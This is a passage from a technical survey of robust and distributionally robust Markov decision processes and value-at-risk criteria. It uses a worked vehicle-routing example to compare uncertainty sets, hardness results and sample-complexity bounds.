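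Each of the n towns becomes a state with a single action, so there is no policy to choose. Nature sets the probability of leaving along each road, under the constraint that the probabilities of arriving at each town also add up to 1. The starting town gives a reward of 1 per visit and the others give nothing, so nature minimizes the return by delaying visits to the start. The constraint on arrivals limits the average time between these visits to at most n steps. Discounting makes irregular visits worth more than regular ones with the same average gap, so the lowest return would come from visiting the start exactly every n steps, which requires a round trip through all the towns. The worst-case return equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) if such a trip exists and is higher if it doesn't, so computing it would also solve the puzzle.

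The constraint on arrivals links the probabilities in different states, which rectangularity forbids. Much simpler links can also make the problem NP-hard. Evaluating a policy is still NP-hard when every state has the same unknown distribution over next states, provided that rewards can depend on the next state. (Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding that proof.) When the set contains only two kernels, evaluating a policy is easy, but finding the best policy is still NP-hard in general.

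Optimal policies may also need to remember the past. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a coin of unknown bias decides which of two states comes next, whatever the current state and action, and the rewards in effect reward correct guesses of the next state. The best stationary policy loses a third of a point per step on average. A better policy plays the same way for two steps, then always bets on the side it saw first. From then on it loses at most a quarter of a point per step. With γ = 0.9, this raises the floor from −3.33 to about −2.66. The set of biases is convex, so convexity guarantees an optimal stationary policy for s-rectangular sets but not in general.

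These results concern the hardest cases. The planner can still solve the two-leg journey by hand, and approximate methods exist for larger problems, but the planner no longer has an algorithm that works reliably and quickly on every instance.

### Which sets dynamic programming can handle

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to rectangular sets, usually with a separate proof for each. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) instead set out to identify all the sets on which dynamic programming gives the correct robust value for every stationary policy, reward function, starting distribution and discount factor.

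Their answer depends on a condition that they call simultaneous solvability. A single kernel in the set must solve all of the Bellman equation's separate minimisation problems at once, whatever the objectives are. The wind example does not meet this condition, because no wind is worst for both legs. The worst wind for the first leg gives crash probabilities of 5% on the first leg and 1% on the second, and the worst wind for the second leg gives 1% and 5%.

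A special case shows why the condition is necessary. When γ is 0 and the policy chooses actions uniformly at random, each state's worst-case value is its lowest expected reward. The rewards are arbitrary, so the minimisation problems are too. Dynamic programming adds up the separate minima, weighted by the chance of starting in each state. If every state is a possible start, this sum is correct only when a single kernel attains all the minima.

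For closed convex sets, the condition holds only if the set is rectangular. Roughly, this is because each corner of the range of possibilities in a state is the unique worst case for some choice of rewards. The set must therefore contain every combination of corners, one from each state, and convexity fills in everything between them. Some non-convex sets satisfy the condition without being rectangular, but only by containing extra kernels that are never the only worst case, so they don't help in practice. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that no other kind of convex set works for all rewards. The remaining options are to restrict the rewards, give the controller more information, or do without dynamic programming.

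### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, took the first option. They assume that a small number r of underlying factors drive all the transitions:

P(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′).

Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known, non-negative and add up to 1. Nature chooses each factor independently from its own set, which makes the resulting set of kernels "r-rectangular". Many states share the same factors, so changing one factor changes the dynamics of every state that shares it.

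The method requires rewards that depend on the current state and action but not on the next state. The worst-case value of an action is then

r(s, a) + γ Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) · [ min over wᵢ of Σ wᵢ(s′) v(s′) ], with the inner sum over next states s′.

The minimisation in brackets does not involve s or a, so the same choice of factors is worst for every state, and simultaneous solvability holds for the problems that actually arise. If rewards depend on the next state, the worst factor for one state may make a next state likely when the worst factor for another state makes it unlikely. The coin example has such rewards and is r-rectangular with a single factor.

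The condition is awkward for safety problems because the cost of a crash is naturally assigned to the transition that causes it. A modeller can add a "crashed" state that incurs the cost one step later. But legs that share a factor must then also share that state, even if the vehicle should resume from a different place after crashing on each leg.

A more serious objection comes from Grand-Clément and colleagues, who prove that, under the reward condition, a closed r-rectangular set gives every stationary policy the same robust value as the smallest sa-rectangular set around it. Goyal and Grand-Clément had described their factor model as significantly less conservative than earlier ones, and in their experiments its policy did better than an s-rectangular policy in both the worst case and the nominal case. Given the later theorem, this advantage can't come from the links between states and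 probably comes from comparing the factor model with a rectangular set that allowed larger errors. Factors may still be a sensible way to decide how large a rectangular set should be.

A factor model can't represent the wind either. Its weights are non-negative, so a factor that makes a crash more likely in one state can't make the same crash less likely in another.

### Deviation budgets and k-rectangular sets

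A second family of models limits how often nature can depart from the nominal kernel. The "lightning does not strike twice" model allows at most a fixed number of departures in a run. The planner adds a counter j to the state for the number of departures remaining. At each step, nature either follows the nominal kernel, which leaves j unchanged, or picks the worst kernel from a rectangular set, which lowers j by one. Dynamic programming works on the enlarged states.

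Suppose both shortcuts have a nominal crash probability of 3%, and nature can raise it to 4% on one leg only. A rectangular model allows 4% on both legs, values each shortcut at 56, and takes two detours for 120. The budget model works backwards from the second leg:

- **No departure left:** the shortcut is worth 67, so the planner takes it.
- **One departure left:** the shortcut guarantees only 56, so the planner takes the detour for 60.

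Taking the shortcut on the first leg guarantees 67 + 60 = 127 if nature waits and 56 + 67 = 123 if nature strikes immediately. The planner takes the shortcut, which gives it a floor of 123.

To follow this policy on the second leg, the vehicle must know whether the crash probability on the first leg was 3% or 4%, but it only sees whether it crashed. In this small case the planner could commit to both shortcuts in advance and still guarantee 123, but in general the optimal policy uses the counter. Grand-Clément's notes describe this as a major difference from ordinary robust MDPs, where the controller observes only states and actions. The counter is observable if, for instance, each departure from the nominal kernel produces a transition that the kernel rules out.

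A k-rectangular set generalises the idea to problems that have a fixed number of steps and never repeat a state. The kernels chosen for earlier states determine which kernels are still possible for the remaining states. The ambiguity set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, the earlier choices can leave at most k different sets of possible kernels. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because earlier choices never restrict later ones, and a budget of K departures has k = K + 1. The planner adds a label to the state to identify the current set of possible kernels, which multiplies the number of states by at most k.

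The wind is not k-rectangular for any finite k, because each crash probability on the first leg leaves a different one for the second. It would be 3-rectangular if it had only two directions, one giving crash probabilities of 5% on the first leg and 1% on the second, and the other giving the reverse. The planner then takes the first shortcut, learns the direction, and takes the second shortcut only if it is the sheltered one. The floor is 134, and if the first leg was the sheltered one, the expected return is 89 + 60 = 149. A wind gauge would show the direction here, but when the controller can't measure the common cause, the guarantee applies to a policy that the controller can't carry out. The number k can also be very large, and it is unclear how to extend the definition to problems without a fixed end.

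### Coupled norm balls

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) keeps the links between states and does without a robust Bellman equation. Its uncertainty set contains every kernel whose L_p distance from the nominal kernel, measured over all states and actions together, is at most β. L_p distances include the sum of absolute errors (p = 1) and Euclidean distance (p = 2).

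They argue that the standard hardness proof doesn't apply to these sets, because it encodes a difficult problem in a large number of linear constraints and a ball has only one constraint, on its size. This doesn't by itself prove that the problem is easy. Wang and Si report that a polynomial-time method now exists for evaluating a policy in the L1 case.

The approach splits the ball into infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing β among the states and actions. For a given division b, the worst kernel has a simple form: it shifts probability in the same direction k everywhere, by an amount proportional to b. Substituting this gives

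robust return = nominal return − γ · max over b and k of [ ⟨k, v⟩ ⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ ⟨k, v_b⟩) ].

Angle brackets denote the sum of products. The vector v is the policy's nominal value in each state, d counts its discounted visits to each state, and v_b is the value it would have if b were the reward. Nature therefore uses its budget in states that the policy visits often and shifts probability away from valuable next states. The denominator accounts for how this shift changes the visits.

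The radius must be small enough for every kernel in the ball to be valid, and this restriction matters for safety. The method excludes any ball that would let a 3% crash probability rise above 6%, because by symmetry that ball would also let the probability fall below zero.

The volume comparison that Kumar and colleagues use to motivate their work overstates how pessimistic a sensible rectangular planner would be. They show that the smallest rectangular set around a coupled Euclidean ball is larger in volume by a factor exponential in the number of states, but a sensible planner would not build the set that way. Suppose a planner estimates the crash probabilities on 100 legs, with independent and roughly normal errors of equal size. A ball that contains the truth with 95% confidence lets the sum of the crash probabilities rise by about 110 standard errors, and the smallest rectangular set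 around the ball allows about 1,100. If the planner instead gives each leg its own upper limit, chosen so that all 100 hold together with 95% confidence, the total is about 330. Ignoring the links in this case triples the allowance for error, which is a large increase but far from exponential.

### Learning under the average-reward criterion

Wang and Si avoid computing the worst kernel. They replace the discounted return with the long-run average reward per step and assume that nature picks one kernel and keeps it. A policy's regret is the total reward it loses relative to the best average achievable under the true kernel. They prove that a learning policy is optimal for the robust problem if its regret grows more slowly than time under every kernel in the set, because the regret's effect on the average vanishes. This holds whether or not the set is rectangular. The robust value is then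 the best average achievable by a planner who knows the kernel, minimized over all kernels in the set.

Suppose the vehicle makes the two-leg journey every day, and the wind always blows in the same one of two possible directions. The rectangular planner still gets 120 a day, and always taking both shortcuts gives 134. A vehicle that learns which leg is sheltered can take the shortcut on that leg and the detour on the other, for a long-run average of 149 a day under either wind.

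The theorem has two weaknesses as a safety guarantee. First, it requires the MDP to be "weakly communicating", which roughly means that the controller can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. A vehicle that can wreck itself permanently will usually violate this condition, and Wang and Si construct an MDP that violates it and in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time. Second, a finite number of crashes doesn't change a long-run average. Standard learning policies keep exploring, so their total shortfall below the robust average can grow without limit.

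Wang and Si propose a policy that keeps this shortfall bounded. It follows the best policy for the worst-case kernel while running a statistical test of whether the data fit that kernel. If the test rejects the kernel, the policy switches to learning for the rest of the current stage. The stages grow longer and false alarms become rarer. The expected total reward never falls more than a constant below the robust average, whatever the horizon, though for a vehicle that constant may still be as large as the loss from several crashes.

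### Fixed and changing kernels

This credit for learning depends entirely on the kernel staying the same. For a closed, convex, rectangular set, the robust value is the same whether nature commits to one kernel or picks a new one at every step.

In the game against nature from the previous section, nature's best reply to a stationary policy is a fixed kernel, so nature gains nothing by changing the kernel over time. The optimal robust policy is also a best response to one fixed kernel, so learning from the history can't raise the worst-case return, even if the kernel never changes.

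This equivalence is a strength when the environment drifts. A robust policy computed for a fixed but unknown kernel also protects against tyre wear and changing weather, as long as the kernel stays within the set at every step. In the wind example, if the wind can change between the legs, the vehicle may face a 5% crash probability on both, even though the two probabilities add up to 6% at every moment. The value of 90 for two shortcuts is then correct, and 134 is too high.

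Grand-Clément's notes show that if nature picks the kernel at each step after seeing the current state, every ambiguity set gives stationary policies the same robust values as the smallest s-rectangular set containing it. If nature also sees the action, the same holds for the smallest sa-rectangular set. In both cases, links between states in the original set don't affect these values. A planner can therefore justify a linked set only by arguing that the kernel changes slowly, or that its changes don't depend on the vehicle's position.

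For linked sets, the difference between a fixed and a changing kernel can be large. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process with two states earns a reward of 1 whenever it stays where it is. One kernel sends it to the first state from anywhere, another sends it to the second, and the set contains all mixtures of the two. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is at least about 4.99 under any fixed mixture. That guarantee fails if nature can alternate between the two kernels, because the process then moves at every step and the return is 0.

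The same equivalence makes rectangular planning pessimistic when the kernel is fixed. In the previous section's daily journey, the robust planner always took the detour, for a value of 600, because the crash probability could be as high as 3.5%. If the probability is actually 1%, the lowest value in the set, taking the shortcut every day is worth about 882, but the robust planner never takes it and so never learns how often it leads to a crash. Under every crash probability in the set, any mixture of shortcuts and detours, however the planner chooses between them, has an expected return of at least 596. Trying the shortcut would therefore lower the guaranteed expected return by at most 4, for a possible gain of about 280, but the max-min criterion still rules it out.

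## Distributionally robust MDPs and uncertainty about the kernel's distribution

A robust planner prepares for the worst kernel in the set, even if that kernel is rare. Often the planner also knows something about how likely each kernel is. For example, a road may have a 10% crash probability on icy days, but most days aren't icy. Distributionally robust MDPs were meant to use this kind of knowledge, although the name now covers two different models.

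Xu and Mannor's *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) treats the kernel itself as random. The planner knows only a set 𝒱 that contains the kernel's probability distribution, and maximises the expected return under the worst distribution in 𝒱.

Most recent papers on reinforcement learning use "distributionally robust MDP" for a simpler model, the robust MDP of the previous sections, which attaches no probabilities to the kernels. For example, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a distributionally robust MDP by a set of kernels centred on a nominal kernel, and maximises the worst-case return over that set. The name still makes some sense, because each row of a kernel is a probability distribution over next states. But a guarantee against the worst kernel is stronger than a guarantee against the worst distribution over the same kernels, so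 readers have to check which one a paper offers.

### Static and resampled kernels

If the kernel is random, it matters how often nature draws it. Nature draws a static kernel once, before the run, and keeps it. It draws a resampled kernel afresh at every step, independently of everything that has happened, and the controller doesn't see the draw. A hidden fault in a vehicle's brakes gives a static kernel, while a road surface that changes unpredictably from day to day is closer to a resampled one. (The literature's own word "stationary" is a trap here. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, use it for a kernel that nature fixes once, whereas Grand-Clément's notes use it for fresh draws from a distribution that stays the same.)

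Suppose the shortcut's crash probability is 10% with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise, for a mean of 3%. The expected return of a single trip is 67 whether the kernel is resampled or static. Suppose also that a second vehicle attempts the shortcut whenever the first one crashes, and the cargo is lost only if both crash. If the kernel is resampled, the chance of losing the cargo is 0.03², or 0.09%. If the kernel is static, the chance is 0.3 × 0.1², or 0.3%, because both vehicles face the same crash probability. In the static case, a planner who uses the mean crash probability for both attempts would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three.

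Memory also helps only when the kernel is static, as it did with the fixed wind. One crash shows that the crash probability is 10%, which makes the shortcut worth −10, so the planner should then switch to the detour.

### Why only the mean kernel matters under resampling

Let P̄ᵗ be the mean of the distribution from which nature draws the kernel at step t. A policy has the same expected return under the random kernels as under the fixed sequence P̄⁰, P̄¹, P̄² and so on. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves this by induction over the steps:

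1. Both processes start in the same way, so they give the same probability to every possible starting state.
2. Suppose they give the same probability to every history up to step t. After a history that ends in state s, the policy picks an action a with the same probability in both.
3. The kernel Pᵗ is independent of the history and of a. The probability of moving to s′ is therefore the average of Pᵗ(s′ | s, a) over the draw, which is P̄ᵗ(s′ | s, a).
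4. So both processes also give the same probability to every history up to step t + 1.

The return is a function of the history, so its whole distribution, including its expectation and low quantiles, is the same in both processes. Resampling turns ignorance about each day's kernel into ordinary chance variation, and only the mean kernel remains unknown.

Yu and Xu reach the same result for expected returns with a different argument, which also covers static kernels. They assume a fixed number of stages, a separate set of states for each stage, and independence between the kernel's rows for different states. The probability of a path is then a product of transition probabilities from different states, which are independent, so its mean is the product of their means. The argument fails for the spare vehicle, which returns to a state that the first vehicle has already visited. It also fails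 for the wind over two legs, because one wind determines the crash probabilities in both states.

The planner can now replace the set of distributions 𝒱 with the set of their means, 𝒫̄, and solve

max over π of [ min over P̄ in 𝒫̄ of E(R | π, P̄) ].

This is a robust MDP. Robust value iteration can solve it if three conditions hold. First, 𝒱 must be a product of sets 𝒱(s), one for each state, with independent draws across states, which makes 𝒫̄ s-rectangular. Second, 𝒫̄ must be convex. This holds if each 𝒱(s) contains all mixtures of its members, because the mean of a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of their means. Third, 𝒫̄ must be compact, so that a worst mean exists. Since probabilities are bounded, 𝒫̄ is compact if it contains its boundary. Under these conditions, some stationary policy is optimal, and nature gains nothing by changing the distribution between steps.

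### What knowledge of the mean is worth

Suppose the shortcut's crash probability can be anything from 0 to 10%, but its mean lies between 2% and 3.5%. A planner who assumes the worst probability values the shortcut at 100 − 1100 × 0.10 = −10 and takes the detour, which is worth 60. If the planner instead assumes the worst mean, the shortcut is worth 100 − 1100 × 0.035 = 61.5, so the planner takes it.

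This gain of 71.5 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the bound on the mean is correct. Test trips on randomly chosen days estimate the mean directly, but trips all taken on one day estimate only that day's crash probability.

The second is that nature draws a new crash probability every day. A mean crash probability of 3.5% is compatible with 10% on 35% of days and zero on the others. If each day brings a new draw, a vehicle that takes the shortcut every day averages 61.5 in the long run. If nature draws only once, there is a 35% chance that the vehicle averages −10 for as long as it operates. Before that draw, 61.5 is still the correct expectation, but it is an average over possible outcomes, and the operator will see only one of them.

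Xu and Mannor describe the planner's knowledge by nested confidence sets, each with a lower bound on the probability that it contains the kernel. Suppose the crash probability is at most 2% on at least 85% of days, and never above 10%. The worst distribution puts exactly 85% of the days at 2% and the rest at 10%, which gives a mean of 3.2% and a floor of 64.8. For any number of nested sets, the worst distribution gives each set only the minimum probability required, always at the worst point available.

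Yu and Xu extend this to sets that may be disjoint, such as one for icy days and one for dry days, and to constraints on means and variances. In their simulations of machine replacement and path planning, the resulting policies did better than nominal, robust and nested-set policies. But because the problem reduces to means, information about the variance of the crash probability, or about the shape of its distribution, raises the guaranteed expected return only if it narrows the range of possible means, which it can't do if the planner already knows the mean exactly.

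Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, add sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The planner starts from N estimated kernels, perhaps one per day of testing, and considers every distribution over kernels within distance α of those estimates. Grand-Clément's notes show that the possible mean kernels are the averages of the N kernels after nature shifts each one, with an average shift of at most α.

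On the one-leg journey, if the daily estimates average 3% and α is half a percentage point, nature can raise the mean to 3.5%, and the floor is 61.5 again. Variants of the Wasserstein distance that penalise large shifts more heavily all give the same answer, because nature can shift every estimate by the same half point. Except near the edges, where a probability would fall below zero, a Wasserstein ball over random kernels is equivalent to a ball of the same radius around the average kernel.

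### Static kernels are hard even when there are only two

Yu and Xu call the static model attractive for statistical reasons but hard to solve. Two special cases illustrate the difficulty. If the planner knows the distribution exactly, the problem is a "multi-model MDP", which Grand-Clément's notes describe as intractable in general, even when only two kernels are possible. If the planner knows only which kernels are possible, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst kernel, so the problem becomes an ordinary max-min problem over a list of kernels.

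*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that the max-min problem is NP-hard even with only two kernels. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to split a collection of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. Each number w becomes a choice between turning left and turning right. Under one kernel, a left turn has cost w and a right turn has cost zero, and under the other kernel these costs are swapped. If a controller fixes its turns in advance, its cost is the total of the left-turn numbers under one kernel and the total of the remaining numbers under the other. The larger of these totals is at least half the grand total, and equals half only if the numbers split evenly. A method that always found the best policy could therefore also solve the partition problem.

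Tossing a coin at every fork would also cost half the grand total on average, without solving anything. Li therefore adds a second fork with a small extra cost that the controller can avoid under both kernels only by not randomising. This extends the hardness proof to randomised policies. In another two-kernel example, one policy has a lower worst-case cost than all its neighbours but isn't the best overall. Methods that improve a policy by small steps, as much of reinforcement learning does, can get stuck at such a policy.

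These hardness proofs apply to policies without memory. In the puzzle, the first fork reveals which kernel is true, and a controller that remembered the result would incur no further penalty. Li leaves out such policies because storing a response to every possible history can take memory that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The multi-model problem is intractable in general even for policies that use the whole history.

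If nature may choose a new kernel at every step, links between states no longer matter and dynamic programming works again. Li points out that Xu and Mannor's model is the case where nature makes this choice at random. Their model is easier to solve, but it is wrong for a hidden brake fault, which persists from one step to the next.

### Which next states a ball allows

When "distributionally robust" refers to a ball around a nominal kernel, the most important choice for safety is the distance that defines the ball. Of the three common choices, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the total variation distance are familiar from robust value iteration. Total variation is half the L1 distance, so a ball of radius σ lets nature move up to probability σ. The third choice, the Wasserstein distance, requires the planner to specify a distance between states. In its simplest version, moving probability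 m over a distance d counts as m × d.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026) give the three definitions together in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Wasserstein and L1 balls, unlike Kullback–Leibler balls, allow next states that the nominal kernel rules out. According to *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026), balls based on the chi-square divergence, another popular choice, exclude these states as Kullback–Leibler balls do.

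Suppose the nominal kernel keeps a vehicle on the road with certainty, for a return of 100. Ending up in a ditch one metre from the road gives a return of −1000, and ending up in a lake 100 metres from the road gives a return of −10,000.

| Ball around the nominal kernel | Worst next-state distribution | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, any finite radius | road with certainty | 100 |
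| Total variation, radius 0.03 | 97% road, 3% lake | −203 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.03 metres | 97% road, 3% ditch | 67 |

Neither hazard affects the Kullback–Leibler floor, and the total variation floor depends on an impossible jump of 100 metres. With the Wasserstein ball, nature could send at most 0.03% of the probability to the lake, which would do less damage than sending 3% to the ditch.

The Wasserstein result looks sensible because distance in metres happens to track the danger in this example. Brake failure has no physical distance to measure, so the planner has to invent one between "brakes working" and "brakes failed". With a radius of 0.03, a distance of 1 allows a 3% chance of failure, while a distance of 0.5 allows 6%. On the one-leg journey, that increase lowers the floor from 67 to 34 and reverses the choice of route.

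For computation, the Wasserstein ball has a dual with a single unknown λ, like the Kullback–Leibler ball. Writing p̄ for the nominal probabilities, b(s′) for the value of each next state, ρ for the distance between states and δ for the radius,

lowest expectation = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λδ + Σ p̄(s) · min over s′ of [ b(s′) + λ ρ(s, s′) ] }.

Nature replaces each nominal next state s with the worst state nearby, subject to a penalty of λ per unit of distance. In the example, the best λ is 1100, which is the damage the ditch does per metre, and the formula gives 100 − 1100 × 0.03 = 67. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Yang with using this duality to turn the robust Bellman update into a finite convex problem.

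Allowing unseen next states can also make the robust long-run average reward useless for choosing between policies. Lu and colleagues prove that with a total variation or Wasserstein ball of any positive radius, the best robust average is the same from every starting state, even if the nominal kernel keeps some states apart. This is convenient for the theory. But if the vehicle can wreck itself permanently, the worst-case kernel can put a little probability on the wreck at every step. Every policy then eventually ends up there, so all policies have the same robust average.

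Learning from experience is also difficult, because the worst kernel may lead to states that the learner never visits under the nominal kernel and so can't evaluate. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) treats efficient online learning with total variation balls as impossible in general for this reason. It therefore assumes known failure states with zero reward and no way out. Moving probability to these states is then at least as harmful as moving it anywhere else, and the learner already knows their value is zero.

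### How much data the balls require

Sample complexity is the number of observed transitions that a planner needs to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. The results below assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the planner can query a simulator of the nominal kernel for any state and action. They also take the radius of the uncertainty ball as given. The planner uses the simulated transitions only to estimate the ball's centre, which is the nominal kernel, so more simulation cannot show whether the ball is large enough to contain the real environment's kernel.

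H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The total variation rate is the best possible, and Jiao and Li (2025) credit it to Shi and colleagues in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The Kullback–Leibler rates come from *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* by Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026).

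| Ball | Samples per state and action |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | H³/ε² |
| Total variation, radius σ | (H²/ε²) · min(H, 1/σ) |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius δ below both p and 1/H² | H³/ε² |
| Kullback–Leibler, δ between 1/H and log(1/p) | at least (H³/ε²) · max(1, δe^δ H, δ²/(pH)) |
| Kullback–Leibler, δ of log(1/p) or more | 1/p |

With a total variation ball, a robust policy takes less data to learn than an ordinary one. At every step nature can send probability σ to the worst state, which effectively shortens the planning horizon, because events more than about 1/σ steps ahead hardly affect the comparison between policies. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, a robust planner needs about a tenth as much data as an ordinary planner. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on the smallest transition probability.

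With a Kullback–Leibler ball, robustness usually makes learning more expensive, because nature can multiply the probability of a rare outcome many times over. A small error in estimating that probability then becomes a large error in the robust value. For δ up to 1, Wang and colleagues' upper bound is the ordinary rate multiplied by

min( e^(2δ/p), 1 + 2√δ/p, 2/p ) + √δ H.

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, the ball lies inside the total variation ball of radius 0.1. The upper bound is then about 18 times the ordinary rate if the rarest transition has a probability of 3%, and about 300 times if it has a probability of 0.1%. The lower bound is only about twice the ordinary rate in both cases, so it remains open how much rare transitions raise the rate at this radius. For larger radii and very small p, the lower bound also grows in proportion to 1/p.

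Once δ reaches log(1/p), nature can put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal kernel allows. For a 3% crash probability, this happens at a radius of about 3.5, and the shortcut's floor falls to −1000. The planner then only needs to know which next states are possible. Seeing the rarest one takes about 1/p samples, and the sample bound no longer depends on the accuracy ε.

Jiao and Li show how to learn with a total variation ball without storing an estimate of the kernel. Their method is a version of Q-learning, which updates the value of an action from one observed transition at a time. When the observed next state has a value above a threshold, the method replaces it with a fixed bad state. This imitates the worst kernel, which moves probability from the best outcomes to the worst. The method stores one number per state and action and can learn from a single long run,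 without a simulator. Even with a simulator, it needs H times as much data as the best possible rate requires.

For long-run average rewards, Lu and colleagues prove a single bound for Kullback–Leibler, total variation and Wasserstein balls, which grows as 1/p². For total variation, this factor is probably a by-product of the shared proof, because they also list an earlier bound without it, under a stronger assumption about the MDP.

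Wasserstein balls can also cover estimation error, with a radius that shrinks as data accumulate. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves that a planner can then have both a valid bound on performance and a nearly optimal policy. This can require a lot of data. With N samples, the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε falls roughly as e^(−cNεᵐ), where m grows with the dimension of the random disturbance. Halving the radius takes eight times as many samples if m is 3, and 64 times as many if m is 6.

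## Value-at-risk of return under a known kernel

The floors in the last three sections all concern the expected return. Value-at-risk (VaR) instead sets a floor for single runs, under one kernel taken as known. For a return R and a level α,

VaR_α(R) = the largest z for which P(R < z) ≤ α.

VaR_α(R) is at least b exactly when P(R < b) ≤ α. Engineers call the second condition a chance constraint. Maximising VaR at the 5% level therefore means finding the highest b for which some policy returns less than b on at most 5% of runs.

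VaR does not measure how far the bad runs fall short. In the one-leg journey, if a crash returned −10,000 instead of −1,000, the shortcut's expected return would drop from 67 to −203, but its VaR at the 5% level would still be 100.

### Upper and lower quantiles

Two definitions of VaR are in use, and they disagree when the probability of a bad outcome is exactly α. Suppose the shortcut's crash probability is exactly 5%. The upper convention, which this comparison uses, takes the largest z with P(R < z) ≤ 5%, which is 100. The lower convention takes the smallest z with P(R ≤ z) ≥ 5%, which is −1000. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), who also use the upper convention, explain the difference in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* with a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. Every number from 0 to 1 is a median of the payment, and the upper convention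 picks 1 while the lower picks 0.

Exact ties are rare when the probabilities are estimates, but the choice of convention affects the details of the exact methods below.

### A risk budget for two legs

Now suppose the journey has two legs. Each leg has a detour worth 60 and a shortcut with a 3% chance of a crash, independent of the other leg.

| Plan | Possible returns | Expected return | VaR at 2% | VaR at 5% | VaR at 6% |
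|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two detours | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| One shortcut | 160 (97%), −940 (3%) | 127 | −940 | 160 | 160 |
| Two shortcuts | 200 (94.09%), −900 (5.82%), −2000 (0.09%) | 134 | −900 | −900 | 200 |

At the 5% level, the best plan takes exactly one shortcut. A Bellman equation with VaR in place of the expectation leads to two. On the second leg, the shortcut has the higher value, 100 against 60. On the first leg, the shortcut followed by a value of 100 gives 200 with probability 97%, so the shortcut is optimal again and the computed floor is 200. The true VaR of that plan is −900, because the chance of at least one crash is 5.91%, although each crash probability is within 5%. The equation doesn't account for the combined risk because VaR lacks the tower property.

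The level α limits the total risk over the whole journey. One shortcut uses 3 of the 5 percentage points, which leaves too few for another. The right route on the second leg therefore depends on the return the vehicle has collected so far. It should take the detour if it has 100 from a successful shortcut, and the shortcut if it has 60 from a detour. Here the planner can fix the order in advance, but if the first leg's return varied by chance, the controller would have to store it.

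### After a crash

Suppose the vehicle takes the shortcut on the first leg and crashes. Its return so far is −1000, and no route on the second leg can bring the total up to the floor of 160. The probability of missing the floor is therefore the same whether the vehicle next takes the detour, the shortcut, or a road that is certain to destroy it. These 3% of journeys already count against the budget, and the VaR criterion does not distinguish between outcomes on them.

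VaR does not constrain what a controller does once the floor is out of reach. This is a serious gap in a safety criterion, because people usually want a controller to be most careful after something has gone wrong. A designer can fill the gap without lowering the VaR by adding a second rule, such as maximising the expected return once the floor is out of reach. But the criterion does not require such a rule, and without one, two controllers that are both optimal for VaR can behave very differently after the same accident.

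On longer journeys the problem can be worse than indifference. Suppose there are 40 such legs. Taking the detour on every leg returns 2400, and each successful shortcut adds 40. A planner who takes two shortcuts, and keeps to detours after any crash, reaches 2480 with probability 94.09%, short of the 95% needed at the 5% level. Planners who keep to detours after a crash can't guarantee more than 2440 at this level.

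But a crash lowers the return by only 1060 compared with a detour, and a controller can recover that loss. If it responds to a crash on either shortcut by taking more shortcuts, it still reaches 2480 provided that it completes 29 of them in total without a second crash. The chance of this is 41% or 43%, depending on which shortcut it crashed on. The overall probability of missing 2480 falls to about 3.4%, so this policy has a VaR of 2480 at the 5% level, and a VaR planner chooses it. The controller therefore takes more risk after the first crash, and the chance that it crashes again is almost 60%. A rule for breaking ties doesn't help, because the two policies aren't tied. The designer would need a separate constraint, for instance on the number of crashes.

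### Adding the remaining goal to the state

Exact methods for VaR restore dynamic programming by giving the controller more to remember. An early approach fixes a target and minimises the probability of missing it, which White studied in 1993. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, build on this idea. The state becomes a pair (s, λ), where λ is the amount that the controller still has to collect. After a reward r, the remaining goal is λ − r. Let F_t(s, λ) be the lowest achievable probability of missing the goal from step t onward. At the end of the run, F is 1 if λ is still positive and 0 otherwise. Before that,

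F_t(s, λ) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F_{t+1}(s′, λ − r(s, a, s′)), with the sum over next states s′.

This is an ordinary Bellman equation, because a probability is the expectation of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The highest VaR at level α is the largest initial target that some policy misses with probability at most α.

On the two-leg journey, the lowest probability of missing 120 is zero. For any target above 120 and up to 160 it is 3%, and for any target above 160 and up to 200 it is 5.91%. These probabilities determine the best VaR at every level below 5.91%, and a planner must accept a risk of at least 5.91% to aim for 200. The method also reproduces the indifference after a crash, because every action has F equal to 1 with 1160 still to collect and one leg left.

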